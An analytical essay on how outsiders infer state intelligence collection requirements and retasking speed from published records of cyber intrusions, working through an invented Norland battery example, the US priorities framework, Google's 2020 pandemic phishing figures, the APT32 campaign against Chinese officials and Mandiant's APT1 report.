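# Inferring State Intelligence Priorities and Retasking Speed from Cyber Targeting

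## What a collection requirement is and how hacking can reveal it

A collection requirement is a government's statement to its intelligence services of something it wants to know, such as the size of a neighbour's wheat harvest or the state of a rival's missile programme. Governments tend to keep these requirements secret because they reveal what the state does not know and where it is about to look. Outsiders therefore have to infer them from other evidence, and computer intrusions provide some. Hackers working for a state break into particular organisations on particular dates. Some victims notice, and some of those victims, or the security companies they hire, publish what they found. Analysts then use the record of who was hacked to infer what the government wanted to know.

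Hacking can reveal a collection requirement only if somebody chose the victims for a reason, and most malicious software isn't aimed at anyone in particular. Guerrero-Saade (2018) argued in *Draw Me Like One of Your French APTs* that a small but significant share is sent to specific people and institutions to meet intelligence requirements, and that the tasking behind those incidents, rather than the code, sets them apart. Tasking is the order or commission that sends a particular unit or contractor to collect against a requirement. Retasking is a change of tasking that moves existing hackers, tools or access to a new subject. The dates of attacks may reveal how quickly a state can retask.

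### From a ministry's question to a published report

In an invented example, the industry ministry of Norland must decide this year whether to subsidise a battery factory. It wants to know how close companies in neighbouring Sudland are to a solid-state battery cheap enough to mass-produce. This need has a deadline, a purpose and a level of detail (cost per cell, failure rates), and it is what an outside analyst would most like to infer.

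The ministry sends its question to the officials who coordinate Norland's intelligence services. They write it up as a requirement on "progress in Sudland's battery industry" and merge it with a navy request about batteries for submarines. The requirement no longer mentions the subsidy decision. Even an analyst who later reconstructed it word for word could not tell whether an economist or an admiral had asked for the information.

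The next step is tasking, in which the coordinators divide the work among officers who recruit human sources, a team that reads patents and trade journals, and a hacking unit. If an engineer answers the question over dinner with one of the officers, the hackers may never receive it. So a requirement can exist without any intrusion, and finding no intrusions at Sudland's battery companies does not show that Norland has no interest in them.

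The hacking unit has to turn a subject into names. Sudland's big manufacturers defend their networks well, so the unit settles on a university laboratory, a maker of test equipment and the law firm that files the patents. From outside, this looks like an attack on a university, an instrument maker and a law firm, and the word "battery" appears nowhere. (Some contractors pick targets before anyone has asked for them, in which case the chain starts here.)

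The intrusion itself adds victims the attackers were not seeking. Guerrero-Saade points out that attackers can aim at a device but often cannot tell who uses it. They will probably have to enter several machines before they know whether they have reached the right one. A catering company that shares a network with the laboratory may end up among the victims.

Much of the work also happens before a victim can see anything. ODNI (2017), a scheme for describing cyber threats from the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies, separates preparatory steps, such as dedicating resources and creating capabilities, from operations against the victim. Guerrero-Saade considers reconnaissance and tool-building the slowest phase of an attack, especially when a unit needs specialised tools for the first time, and names preparation against an unexpected target as the greatest limit on speed.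 If Norland's hackers already have access to Sudland's university networks, they can start collecting on batteries much sooner than if they start from nothing. An outsider who knows only the date of the first intrusion cannot tell whether the order was slow to arrive or the hackers took a long time to carry it out.

Somebody must also detect an intrusion before anyone can infer a collection requirement from it. Guerrero-Saade thinks it likely that a great many careful attackers have gone unseen because they kept to a narrow task and left quietly, whereas those who linger tend to get caught. This is an experienced researcher's guess, and nobody can count the undetected cases, but it is a reason to expect the detected intrusions to be a skewed sample.

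Not every break-in that is detected is made public. The university may prefer to say nothing. A security company may put its findings in a report for paying customers (Guerrero-Saade mentions subscriptions that cost six figures), and what its researchers can describe depends on which networks they can see and what the company gains by publishing. Suppose Norland's unit broke into twelve organisations and Sudland's defenders found three of the break-ins. Fourteen months later, one of the three appears in a blog post about "a victim in the education sector", and the analyst has only that description to work with.

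### A published requirements system

The United States sets its intelligence priorities through the National Intelligence Priorities Framework (NIPF). It keeps the list of priorities secret but has published the rules for making it. *NIPF–What Is It and What Does It Mean for Intelligence Community Priorities?* (2003), an internal article by a staff member of the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, describes a matrix in the framework that links intelligence issues to particular places or organisations. Norland's version would list battery technology along one side and Sudland along the other. The article became public in February 2018 as part of the Edward Snowden archive. *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities*, a commentary from the Federation of American Scientists, calls the framework perhaps the most important administrative tool for managing US intelligence.

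The governing directive is ODNI's *National Intelligence Priorities Framework*, which John Ratcliffe signed as Director of National Intelligence in January 2021. FAS still listed that version as the latest in July 2026. Under the directive, the President and the National Security Advisor determine the top tier of priorities. Cabinet departments submit their intelligence needs, senior experts assigned to each topic judge between competing proposals, and only the Director may change a priority. Every collection requirement must carry a code from the framework. Managers for each kind of collection translate the priorities into requirements. The Director approves requirements and directs the tasking of the agencies, with exceptions for the President and for some military collection.

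A priority is broader than a requirement, and a requirement is broader than a tasking. An intrusion is most directly evidence about a tasking. Inferring the requirement behind the tasking needs a further argument, and so does inferring the national priority behind the requirement.

American rules also give some idea of how quickly priorities can change. In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on the President's Intelligence Priorities* (2022), President Biden told senior officials to update his list of priorities at least every two years. The memorandum also lets the Director, in consultation with the National Security Advisor, raise any item in the framework to "Priority 1" in a crisis, for up to 180 days at a time. The 2021 directive likewise allows ad hoc changes for emerging issues. Retasking after a sudden event would normally go through these exceptions instead of the routine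 update. Neither document gives a figure for how long an agency takes to act on a change.

One such change leaked in 2025. Officials under Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, sent agency heads a classified "collection emphasis message" about Greenland, according to a Wall Street Journal story reproduced in thinc.blog's *US Steps Up Greenland Surveillance* (2025). They asked for more information about the island's independence movement and local attitudes to American mining, and for the names of people in Greenland and Denmark who supported US aims. SAN's *US reportedly intensifying intelligence-gathering efforts on Greenland* lists the CIA and the NSA among the recipients. All of this rests on one newspaper's two anonymous sources, though Gizmodo's *U.S. Amps Up Spying on Greenland and Denmark* reports that Gabbard responded by blaming the "deep state" for the leak.

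The Greenland message is useful because it is so specific. These accounts don't show that it led to any hacking. But if an outsider had found American hackers in a Greenlandic politician's mailbox that summer, they could have safely inferred that the United States was interested in Greenland, but not the three actual questions. Some orders need no inference because the press reports them. *Hegseth orders cyber, intelligence agencies to prioritize election defense* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes an order that Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave in September 2026 and that the press had within the month.

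American documents show what a requirements system can look like and where a question can change before it reaches a hacker. They are not evidence of how China, Russia or Iran sets its priorities.

### Who does the hacking, and how outsiders group it

States use intelligence officers, soldiers and private contractors to hack. The NSA had its own hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations. *The Unfortunate Many*, a blog post by the security vendor Recorded Future, cites a 2015 report that tied Unit 78020 of the Chinese army to espionage around the South China Sea. A contractor that writes hacking tools for one government can resell them to another, so the two governments' operations may look alike.

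Outsiders rarely know any of this at first. They start with a suspicious file on a computer. *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) sets out the scheme that many analysts use to get from such a file to an actor. In every intrusion event, an adversary uses a capability (tools and techniques) over some infrastructure (servers, domains, addresses) against a victim. These four elements are the corners of the diamond. Most are unknown at first, so the analyst works from a known corner to an unknown one and gives each entry its own level of confidence. For example, the file on the university's computer might contact a server that also appears in other organisations' logs, which points to more victims and perhaps more files. Events against one victim form a "thread", and threads with enough features in common form an "activity group".

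A threat group is a set of intrusions that analysts attribute to one actor because tools, infrastructure and habits match. Outsiders name these groups, and one group can have several names. APT28, Fancy Bear and Sofacy are the same group, as Trackr.Live notes in its guide to filling in the diamond. Victimology, the study of whom hackers attacked and what those victims have in common, usually takes the threat group as its unit, so an error in grouping intrusions causes errors in the victim list. Cisco Talos' *Compartmentalized threat modeling* warns that several actors can share one attack, each handling a part of it. If one crew breaks in and sells the access to another, a single profile will mix the two crews' motives.

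Trackr.Live also keeps separate fields for the adversary's operator, who carries out the attack, and its customer, which in a state operation is the agency or programme behind it. In the invented case, the hacking unit is the operator, and the industry ministry, a step further back, wants the question answered. Nearly all the technical evidence concerns the operator, but the requirement comes from the people behind the operation.

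Attribution, or deciding who was responsible, comes in degrees. DomainTools' *Conceptualizing a Continuum of Cyber Threat Attribution* argues that every analyst does attribution to some degree, and places at one end of the scale the clustering of similar technical behaviour with no claim about who carried it out. *Six Signals for Threat Attribution* divides the task into a tactical level (what happened on the machines), an operational level (what the campaign was and who ran it) and a strategic level (who bears responsibility and why it matters politically). Its six signals are the victim, the intent behind the targeting, tradecraft, tools, infrastructure and traces of identity.

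The first two items on that list are also the evidence needed to infer a requirement. If analysts attribute an intrusion to Norland partly because the victim makes batteries, they cannot then count the intrusion as fresh evidence that Norland wants battery secrets. They have to identify the state from tools, infrastructure and habits instead, though these can also be faked. Attackers on the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea copied a fragment of metadata from a North Korean group's malware into their own, apparently to have North Korea blamed. Guerrero-Saade doubts that such tricks fool experts for long, but a government under pressure may act before the experts have finished.

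### Standing interest, new priority or easy target

Suppose the attribution is sound, and a battery laboratory appears among the victims of a Norland group. The laboratory could have become a victim in at least three ways.

Norland may have a standing interest in Sudland's energy research, which its hackers have targeted for years. In that case, the laboratory intrusion fits the older record and is not evidence of a new order. If batteries are a new priority, an analyst would look for a change in the group's own history, such as a unit that used to read diplomats' mail and now targets materials science. The laboratory may also simply have been easy to hack. MCSI's *A Security Professional’s Guide to the Diamond Model* (2022) distinguishes attackers who pick a victim of special interest from those who send bait to many people and wait for anyone to respond. If the same week's victims include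 a dental practice and a bus company, all running the same unpatched software, the shared vulnerability is a better explanation for the choice of victims than a collection requirement.

A single hacked laboratory is consistent with all three. To tell them apart, the analyst needs to know the group's earlier victims and have some idea of which similar organisations it passed over.

Recorded Future's post gives a small example of what a new priority looks like. Greg Reith, a threat analyst at T-Mobile, described a Chinese state group that had never worked on telecoms before but began reconnaissance in that field and obtained telecoms tools from another Chinese group. He thought China's new five-year plan had put more weight on communications at the time. Nobody can check the story because Reith gave no group name or dates, and the post is advertising for the vendor's product. Still, he was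 right to compare the group's behaviour with its own past instead of just counting attacks on telephone companies.

### The other "intelligence requirements"

A search for "intelligence requirements" and "cyber" mostly turns up a large literature advising companies on how to write requirements for their own security teams, rather than work on what states want to collect. In *A Requirements-Driven Approach to Cyber Threat Intelligence*, a guide from the security company Mandiant, Collier, Ronis and colleagues define such a requirement as a need to collect, analyse, produce or disseminate threat intelligence. Their example is a firm that keeps catching intrusion attempts by financial criminals who resemble several Russia-based groups. A requirement to study "Russian cyber crime" would be too broad to act on, so they advise the firm to work out which people, processes and technologies the criminals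 are likely to target and write a separate requirement for each.

The words overlap because both practices descend from the same government routine of asking, collecting, analysing and reporting, but each side wants information about the other. Norland's requirement is to find out how good Sudland's batteries are. The Sudland laboratory's requirement might be to find out which foreign states want its battery data, which it would do by inferring Norland's requirement from Norland's attacks. From here on, "requirement" means the state's requirement.

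### Who uses the inference

Security teams at likely targets use inferred collection requirements to decide what to prepare for. According to Recorded Future's post, a company that is not an Iranian nuclear contractor is unlikely to interest Israel's hackers and can leave them out of its planning, while an American telecoms company should expect Chinese or Russian hackers. Executives can also use these inferences for business decisions. *Cyber Intelligence Tradecraft Report* (Ettinger, 2019), which drew on interviews with 32 US organisations, lists whether to open a line of business in a foreign country among the questions that cyber intelligence can inform. For example, a battery company considering a joint venture in Norland would want to know what Norland's hackers had been reading.

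Governments use such inferences more broadly, from deciding which industries to warn to judging what a rival is worried about. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), which has a section on cyber threats, goes to policymakers, military commanders and domestic law enforcement. ODNI can draw on intercepts and human sources as well as victim lists, while a company or an academic may have little other evidence.

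The advice to discount unlikely attackers is therefore riskier than it sounds. The law firm and the instrument maker in Sudland would each have reasonably concluded that a foreign industry ministry had no interest in them.

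## Building a record of who was targeted

The law firm and the instrument maker in Sudland look like battery targets only when someone compares them with the university laboratory and notices that the same hackers attacked all three. Comparing them requires a record with one row per attack and the same columns filled in for each.

### What goes on each line

The analyst first has to choose what to count. Suppose that, in one campaign, Norland's hackers send 400 emails to one university and a single email to each of three battery companies. If the analyst counts messages, 99% of the effort went to the university. If they count victims, three of the four targets make batteries. If they count campaigns, there is only one, so they have nothing to compare. Victims are usually the best unit for inferring an intelligence requirement, because the hackers have to decide to target each organisation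 but can send it more emails with little further thought.

Published figures use many different units. Three that Google released in April and May 2020 count messages, groups and accounts, and cannot be converted into one another. *Findings on COVID-19 and online security threats*, published on 22 April, reported that Google was detecting 18 million pandemic-related malware and phishing messages a day, from criminals as well as spies. It also reported that more than a dozen government-backed groups were using pandemic themes. A month later, *Updates about government-backed hacking and disinformation* reported that in April Google had warned 1,755 users that government-backed attackers were targeting them, whether or not the attacks used pandemic themes.

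The next column is for how far the attackers got, which four grades cover well enough:

- Scanned: they probed the organisation's systems from outside.
- Phished: they sent somebody there a deceptive message.
- Compromised: they got into an account or a machine.
- Data taken: they copied something out.

Hackers can scan thousands of organisations with little effort and without caring who owns them, so a scan is poor evidence of interest. An email written for one named official is better evidence because somebody had to look the official up. Theft is the most informative because the attackers could choose between files, and their choice is the closest a victim comes to seeing what they were told to collect. A ministry graded only "phished" may still have been of high interest, because its defences may have stopped an attacker who would have taken everything.

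The record needs separate columns for the date of the hostile act, the date of the first public report, the threat group to which the act is attributed, and the state behind that group.

The last column records what the victim holds that others do not. The university's laboratory, for example, might have unpublished failure rates for a new cell. Analysts can easily fool themselves here, because almost every organisation holds something that fits a theory the analyst already has.

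### A lure is not a target

A lure is the subject or document that attackers use to get somebody to open a malicious message, chosen to suit that reader. In its research report no. 65, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, described a series of attacks on an NGO that worked on environmental issues in Southeast Asia. The emails were about economic development and politics in Burma, which mattered to the NGO's work. By themselves, the emails show only what the attackers expected its staff to open.

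In early 2020 almost anybody would open a message about the coronavirus. Google found one state-backed campaign that sent US government employees offers of free meals and coupons from American fast food chains in response to COVID-19, with links to a fake page designed to collect their Google passwords. Neither the mention of the virus nor the mention of fast food was a sound basis for concluding that the foreign government wanted intelligence on that subject.

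The South Korean record supports the same point over several months. QiAnXin's *全球高级持续性威胁（APT）2020年中报告* (2020), a Chinese security company's mid-year review, reports that Kimsuky, a group that mainly attacks South Korean targets for political ends, used lures about the coronavirus, job applicants' CVs, the US Secretary of State and South Korea's parliamentary election within half a year. The subjects changed, but the group kept attacking the same country. SideWinder, a South Asian group, likewise attacked Pakistan with a document about a university's online classes during the epidemic. QiAnXin also found that pandemic lures were mostly in Chinese and aimed at Chinese speakers until early March, while a wave in other languages began in mid-February. The lures spread to other languages as the virus spread to other countries, which is consistent with hackers simply taking their subjects from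 the news.

A record should therefore have one column for the lure and another for the victim. QiAnXin's review of 2020, *全球高级持续性威胁（APT）2020 年度报告* (2021), lists pandemic news as a common lure and separately reports that healthcare had overtaken government as the leading target for the first time, with 23.7% of recorded activity by advanced hacking groups. Only the healthcare figure bears on what states wanted to know. But it covers only what one company recorded, and Chinese companies' claims about pandemic hacking were politically charged at the time. J.D. Work, a cyber conflict specialist at the US Marine Corps University, challenged one such claim, by the rival company Qihoo 360, in *Questioning China's Politicization of Cyber Intelligence During Pandemic*.

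### Google's count of April 2020

Google's count of "over a dozen" government-backed groups became one of the best-known figures on pandemic hacking. It classifies groups by lure, and shows that by late April at least that many had found the pandemic useful for getting people to click. The following month, Google said it was tracking more than 270 targeted or government-backed groups, so the dozen or so were roughly one in twenty. Others may well have used the same theme where Google could not see them.

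Google wrote in the same post that it saw no overall rise in phishing by government-backed groups, "just a change in tactics", so the figure does not show that state hackers had become busier, let alone that a dozen governments had asked for intelligence on the virus. Phishing volumes in March were slightly below those of January and February, perhaps because lockdowns were slowing the hackers down too. The Star's *Covid-19* (2020), a Malaysian newspaper's copy of the Reuters story, nevertheless ran under a headline about state-backed hackers "increasing coronavirus phishing attacks". Read strictly, the headline is defensible, since more of the phishing did concern the coronavirus, but most readers would have taken it to mean that there was more phishing overall.

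Google's analysts also found new attacks on international health organisations, including activity consistent with Charming Kitten, a group usually linked to Iran. They concluded that health agencies and their staff were "becoming new targets as a result of COVID-19". This finding got less attention than the count of lures, and Google gave no figure for it, but it is much better evidence of a changed intelligence requirement.

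The same organisation can be a target in one campaign and a lure in another. Charming Kitten targeted employees of the World Health Organization (WHO). In May Google described hack-for-hire firms, many of them in India, that used the WHO only as a lure. They set up email accounts in its name and wrote mostly to business leaders in finance, consulting and healthcare. An analyst who searched reports for the WHO's name would have counted both campaigns as targeting it.

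### The record for APT32

APT32, also called OceanLotus, is a threat group that security companies link to Vietnam. Its attacks on Chinese officials in early 2020 are often cited as an example of a state turning its hacking to the pandemic very quickly. The evidence comes from one blog post, which Mandiant, then part of the security company FireEye, published on the same day as Google's count.

Henderson, Roncone and colleagues (2020), in *Vietnamese Threat Actors APT32 Targeting Wuhan Government and Chinese Ministry of Emergency*, traced the campaign back to an email sent to China's Ministry of Emergency Management on 6 January 2020. The subject line referred to a report on the results of bids to supply office equipment. (Mandiant translated it as "first quarter results", but the Chinese is closer to "first round", which also fits the early January date.) The email contained a tracking link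 that let the senders see when a recipient had opened it. Mandiant then found more of these links, which pointed to recipients in the Wuhan government and to another account associated with the ministry, but gave no dates for them.

Mandiant also found a malicious file with a pandemic theme. It displayed a Chinese-language copy of a New York Times article about the tracking of travellers from Hubei, the province around Wuhan, while loading malware called METALJACK in the background. Mandiant had not seen how the file reached anyone and named no victim, but the file was linked to the emails because it shared an internet domain with their tracking links. Hackers had used that domain in December in a METALJACK campaign that Mandiant thought probably targeted Southeast Asian countries.

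Stubbs and Satter (2020), in *Vietnam-linked hackers targeted Chinese government over coronavirus response*, the Reuters report, added some details from FireEye. The hackers wrote to a small group of people, at personal as well as work addresses, and planned to follow up with malicious attachments. The case fills three columns of a record:

| | Email to the ministry | Emails to Wuhan officials | Pandemic document |
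|---|---|---|---|
| Date of act | 6 January 2020 | Not given; the campaign ran from at least January to April | Not given; no earlier than the article it copies |
| Lure | Office equipment bids | Not given | News about the coronavirus |
| Victim | Ministry of Emergency Management | Wuhan city government | None named; probably Chinese speakers |
| Grade of contact | Phished | Phished | None established |
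| Link to APT32 | Stated as fact | Stated as fact | "Likely" |
| What the victim holds | Reports on disasters and accidents | Local knowledge of the outbreak | Unknown |
| First public report | 22 April 2020 | 22 April 2020 | 22 April 2020 |

The grade "phished" slightly overstates what the emails did. A tracking link shows that an address works and that somebody reads its mail, which is closer to reconnaissance than to an attempted break-in. FireEye did not know whether the hackers ever got in.

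The entry for what information the ministry holds is also weaker than it looks. Stubbs and Satter place both victims at the centre of Beijing's effort to contain the outbreak, which is plainly true of Wuhan's government. But the ministry mainly deals with natural disasters and industrial accidents. Disease control belonged to the National Health Commission, which is not among the targets Mandiant named. Somebody at the ministry may have seen internal reports on the virus, but this is a guess.

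ThePrint's *Vietnamese hackers targeted key Chinese officials to access coronavirus information* reports that FireEye tied the campaign to APT32 through METALJACK, malware that FireEye believed no other group used. APT32's link to the Vietnamese state is less certain. KrASIA's *Facebook traces advanced hacking group to Vietnamese IT firm* reports that Facebook later traced the group to CyberOne Group, an IT company in Ho Chi Minh City. In an analysis reprinted by The Diplomat, Carl Thayer, a Vietnam specialist at the University of New South Wales, considered several bodies that might house the group, including the Ministry of Public Security and the army's Cyber Command. He also quoted a FireEye analyst who judged in 2016 that the group's targets seemed to serve Vietnamese state interests. Where the attribution to Vietnam rests on that judgement, the choice of victims is not independent evidence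 of what Vietnam wanted.

A day after the report, Vietnam's deputy foreign ministry spokesperson called the accusation "groundless information" and said the country bans all cyber-attacks, according to the ministry's *Remarks by the Deputy Spokesperson of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2020). The denial belongs in the record, but it did not address any of Mandiant's specific claims, and it is weak evidence because a government would probably have issued it whether or not the accusation was true.

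### How the record changed in the retelling

Other people's summaries of this case contain errors that would matter to anyone building a dataset from them. Vavra (2020), writing for the trade publication CyberScoop, said the hackers sent emails "laced with METALJACK malware" to the ministry and Wuhan, which is a higher grade of contact than Mandiant's post reported. Thayer dated the attack on Wuhan, as well as the one on the ministry, to 6 January. CCDCOE's *APT32 attacks on Chinese government (2020)*, an entry in a legal database run by a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, lists Chinese-speaking individuals interested in COVID-19 among the victims. It appears to include them because of the pandemic document, a lure for which Mandiant had no known recipient.

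A record with too little detail can also mislead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Wuhan government and China's Ministry of Emergency Management* (2020), an entry in the American think tank's database of state hacking, gives the month of the report but not the date of the first email. An estimate of Vietnam's retasking speed based on that entry would be off by more than three months.

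Mandiant wrote that it "believes" the campaign was meant to collect intelligence on the crisis. *COVID-19 and the use of offensive cyber operations*, a blog post by the security company Intel 471, presented this inference as fact without any new evidence, stating that the same campaign "highlighted that COVID-19 had become a priority intelligence requirement".

All these accounts go back to one observer, as a copied mistake shows, so they count as one report. Mandiant called Wuhan a province, when it is a city. CCDCOE's entry repeats the mistake, and so does Ankit Panda's commentary in The Diplomat, *Offensive Cyber Capabilities and Public Health Intelligence* (2020).

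### Spying on the outbreak, or on China as usual

Mandiant bases its interpretation mostly on the combination of victims. A Vietnamese group that emails Wuhan's city government in early 2020 is probably interested in the virus. The pandemic document also fits, although a lure is weak evidence. QiAnXin also reported in its mid-year review that APT32 used coronavirus and bird flu documents against Chinese government bodies and research laboratories. The targeting of laboratories is stronger evidence than the documents, but QiAnXin didn't say which laboratories they were or when the hackers approached them.

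Ben Read, a senior manager at FireEye, also argued in ThePrint's story that APT32 is the only such group Vietnam has, so whatever it is doing must be a priority. This would work if the group could do only one thing at a time, but the FireEye analyst whom Thayer quoted thought it could run several campaigns at once. The pandemic may have been one job among many. Stubbs and Satter quote a researcher at the security company ESET who had seen the same malware used in recent months against other East Asian governments and businesses and against Vietnamese dissidents.

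The rival explanation is that APT32 was spying on Chinese officials as it always had. *OceanLotus* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2015) summarises Qihoo 360's finding that the group had spied on Chinese maritime agencies, research institutes and shipping companies for at least three years. QiAnXin (2019) reports that the targets had since widened to almost every important kind of organisation in China. The group would therefore have had reason to write to a Chinese ministry in any January. It was still attacking Chinese targets years later. *Analyzing OceanLotus (APT32)* (Doan, 2025) cites a report of attacks on Chinese security researchers that matched the group's earlier ones.

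The email of 6 January also resembles the group's older work. *海莲花组织针对中国 APT 攻击的最新样本分析* (2019), an analysis by the Chinese security company Antiy, describes files that APT32 aimed at Chinese users from December 2018. One was disguised as suggestions for a company's annual report, a routine business subject like the office equipment bids in the January email. Another was disguised as a CV, and the name on it matches the one in the address that emailed the ministry a year later. The match could be a coincidence, since many Chinese names look alike in Latin letters. If it isn't, the group sent the email from a persona it had made up long before the outbreak.

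The email's early date complicates Mandiant's reading. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations told Reuters that the email preceded the first known infection outside China by a week, and he took this as a sign of how quickly Hanoi had acted. Panda noted that on 6 January Vietnam had little way of knowing how badly the virus might affect it. He still accepted Mandiant's reading, and suggested that Vietnam's experience of SARS in 2003 and its distrust of Beijing had prompted it to seek information early.

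Thayer offered what he called a speculative account of how Vietnam could have known about the disease. In it, Vietnamese agents and monitoring of the Chinese internet pick up the disease in November or December, diplomats ask Chinese officials about it and get poor answers, and the leadership then orders every agency to collect intelligence on the virus. He assumed that press reports of a November warning from American military intelligence were correct. His account doesn't depend on them, because Wuhan's health authority announced a cluster of pneumonia cases on 31 December, which would make the response lag (the time from the trigger to the first known hostile act) six days. He describes how the order could have been given but offers no evidence that it was. He also told ThePrint's reporter that China is Vietnam's "largest intelligence collection target". He meant this to explain the speed,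 but it is an equally good reason to expect the email if there had been no virus.

Mandiant is probably right about the Wuhan emails. Its reading is less certain for the email to the ministry, because the lure, the recipient and the date would all be unremarkable in a year without a pandemic. Both readings could be partly true. APT32 may have started the year with routine spying and some weeks later used the same domains and methods to gather information about the outbreak, which is how retasking would look from outside. The domain's use in December doesn't help decide between the readings, because a group would reuse a domain for new orders as readily as for old ones.

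### What would separate the two readings

The dates of the Wuhan emails would help most, and Mandiant may have them. If APT32 first wrote to Wuhan's officials in the first week of January, the emails would be hard to explain as routine spying. If they began in February, the outbreak could still explain them, but the response would have started later than the well-known early date. Emails to the same officials in the autumn of 2019 would be strong evidence of routine spying.

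A full list of the group's Chinese recipients that winter would be almost as useful. If twenty other ministries received the same message about office equipment in the same week, that would suggest the group was targeting broadly. If the only other recipients were the National Health Commission and the national disease control centre, that would be close to proof of an interest in the virus. The recipients' jobs matter for the same reason, since a message about equipment bids would naturally interest an official who buys furniture but not one who compiles casualty reports.

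The best evidence would be a log of what the hackers searched for in a compromised mailbox, but nobody has published one. It would indicate whether they wanted information about the outbreak, such as case numbers or hospital capacity, or about a routine subject such as the South China Sea. The first known email in a campaign that Mandiant linked to the pandemic dates from 6 January 2020, but Vietnam may have begun to collect intelligence on the virus on some other day.

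## Reading a requirement from the victims

The two readings of APT32's emails differ over what the recipients had in common, which was either knowledge of an outbreak or just a job in the Chinese government. Analysts often face this kind of question when they try to infer what a state wants from a list of victims. They can look for something the victims share that similar organisations lack, for what the hackers sought once inside, and for a matching subject in the state's published plans.

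### What the victims have in common

Norland's hackers attacked a university laboratory, an instrument maker and a law firm, and all three work on batteries. They may also be in the same city, receive government grants and run the same remote-access software. An analyst who searches for a shared trait only once the attacks have happened will find one, because any three organisations have something in common.

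One check is to count the organisations that the hackers left alone. Suppose they attacked two of Sudland's 40 large law firms, and both are among the four that file battery patents. If the hackers chose firms at random, the chance of this would be about 1 in 130. If 30 of the firms, including those four, ran the same vulnerable software and the hackers chose at random among the 30, the chance would be about 1 in 72. But if only those four and one other firm ran it, the chance would be 60%, and the software would explain the choice of victims nearly as well as an interest in battery patents would.

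Nobody publishes a list of organisations that escaped, and such a list would include some that hadn't noticed a break-in. An outsider can still look for the victim that is hardest to explain without an intelligence requirement. *Phish and Chips*, a report by the American email security company Proofpoint, describes Chinese campaigns in spring 2025 against Taiwanese chip companies and against analysts at large investment firms who specialise in those companies. An investment analyst and a chip-testing plant probably run different software and certainly hold different data, so the most obvious link between them is the chip industry.

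### What the hackers looked for

Stolen files can sometimes narrow down who wanted them. In *APT1* (2013), Mandiant linked break-ins at 141 organisations since 2006 to a group it identified as Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. The group took test results, parts lists and descriptions of manufacturing processes, which would help an engineer copy a product. It also took pricing documents and negotiating positions, which would be more useful to a buyer.

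In 2008, APT1 broke into a company in a wholesale industry and, over the next two and a half years, repeatedly got into the email accounts of executives, including the chief executive and general counsel. During that time, news organisations reported that China had negotiated a double-digit cut in the unit price of one of the company's major commodities. Mandiant conceded that this might be a coincidence and that it had no direct evidence of who received the stolen data.

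Investigators usually know less than this. APT1 deleted the archives it had packed the files into, the victims' monitoring rarely recorded the copying, and ordinary use of the machines had often overwritten the traces by the time Mandiant arrived. Very large thefts are also less informative than small ones, because hackers who copy everything don't show which files they wanted. APT1 took 6.5 terabytes from one organisation in ten months.

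Knowing which machines hackers chose to stay in can help show what they were looking for. UNK_DropPitch, the group that wrote to the investment analysts, first used a crude tool to look around a victim's machine. According to Proofpoint, it added remote-management software only if the target seemed to be of interest. Someone with lists of the machines the group kept and the ones it gave up could compare them. Investigators occasionally recover the search terms that hackers typed, as they did at one law firm.

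What hackers search for can also show that they had no interest in the victim's own subject. *Russian cyber-espionage group used stolen cloud data to hack into organizations* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a Russian group that took over an administrator's account at an American organisation in late 2025. The hackers downloaded the whole cloud drive and the staff directories, and searched for emails, passwords and personnel records. They then used the stolen data to help break into a second organisation. An analyst who knew only the first victim's line of business could easily have concluded that the hackers were interested in it.

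### Matching victims to a published plan

Analysts often compare victims with a government's published industrial strategies because they can do so without seeing any stolen files. Mandiant did this for APT1 and reported that the group's victims matched industries China considered strategic, including at least four of the seven "strategic emerging industries" in the 12th Five-Year Plan (2011 to 2015). The seven were energy saving and environmental protection, new information technology, biotechnology, high-end equipment manufacturing, new energy, new materials and new-energy vehicles.

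A group with 141 victims would probably hit most of the plan's seven industries even if it wasn't aiming for them. If each industry accounted for only 1% of the organisations that APT1 might have attacked, a random choice of 141 victims would include a given industry about 76% of the time and would hit five of the seven on average. At 3% each, it would usually hit all seven or miss one. Matching four is therefore no better than chance would produce. The true number may be higher, since Mandiant wrote "at least" four and sorted the victims with a business directory whose categories differ from the plan's. A better test would compare the share of victims in those industries with the share among similar organisations that the group didn't attack.

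The dates don't help much either. APT1 was breaking into companies five years before the plan began. The *Repository of Cases* from ASPI, an Australian think tank, suggests that a rise in the group's attacks after 2010 may be closely tied to the plan. It dates 13 of the 16 attacks on information technology organisations to 2010–2012. But Mandiant warned in a footnote to its timeline that the increase might only reflect the company's own growth and victims' greater awareness of espionage.

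Most of what Mandiant found suggests a much wider assignment. In January 2011 alone, the group broke into the networks of 17 new victims in 10 industries, and Mandiant concluded that it "does not target industries systematically". Some 87% of all the victims had their headquarters in countries where English is the native language, and 17 of the other 19 did business in English. Unit 61398 also required its staff to know English. The simplest reading is that somebody had assigned the unit the English-speaking world. Individual ministries or companies may still have sent it narrower requests, but the list of victims can't show which intrusions came from them.

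Mandiant also used the choice of victims as evidence that APT1 was Unit 61398, so the same victims can't then confirm what the unit was looking for. The attribution has other support, including more than 1,800 remote logins from computers set up for simplified Chinese.

Later plans are at least as broad. PolySwarm, a security vendor, has used China's 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026–2030, to forecast which sectors Chinese hackers will attack. Its list includes semiconductors, AI, quantum computing, advanced materials, industrial software and biotechnology, in the United States, Taiwan, Japan, Germany, South Korea and parts of the EU. The hacking of almost any advanced technology company in those countries would seem consistent with the forecast.

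A plan is more useful when it names something obscure. If Norland's government published a paragraph on ceramic electrolytes, and its hackers then targeted the only three laboratories in Sudland that make them, few people would attribute the match to chance.

### Five explanations for the same victim

A victim that fits a plan may still have been attacked for some other reason. The main possibilities differ in who else the hackers attack around the same time and in what they do once inside:

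| Explanation | Other victims | Behaviour inside |
|---|---|---|
| Specific requirement | Different kinds of organisation linked by one subject | Search for that subject and ignore much else |
| Broad collection | Many subjects, perhaps one country or language | Copy whatever is there, often for months |
| Stepping stone | The victim's customers, suppliers or contacts | Take passwords, directories and network plans |
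| Money | Anyone who can pay, or who holds something saleable | Lock files, demand a ransom or sell the data |
| Easy target | Users of the same vulnerable product | Little, or nothing in particular |

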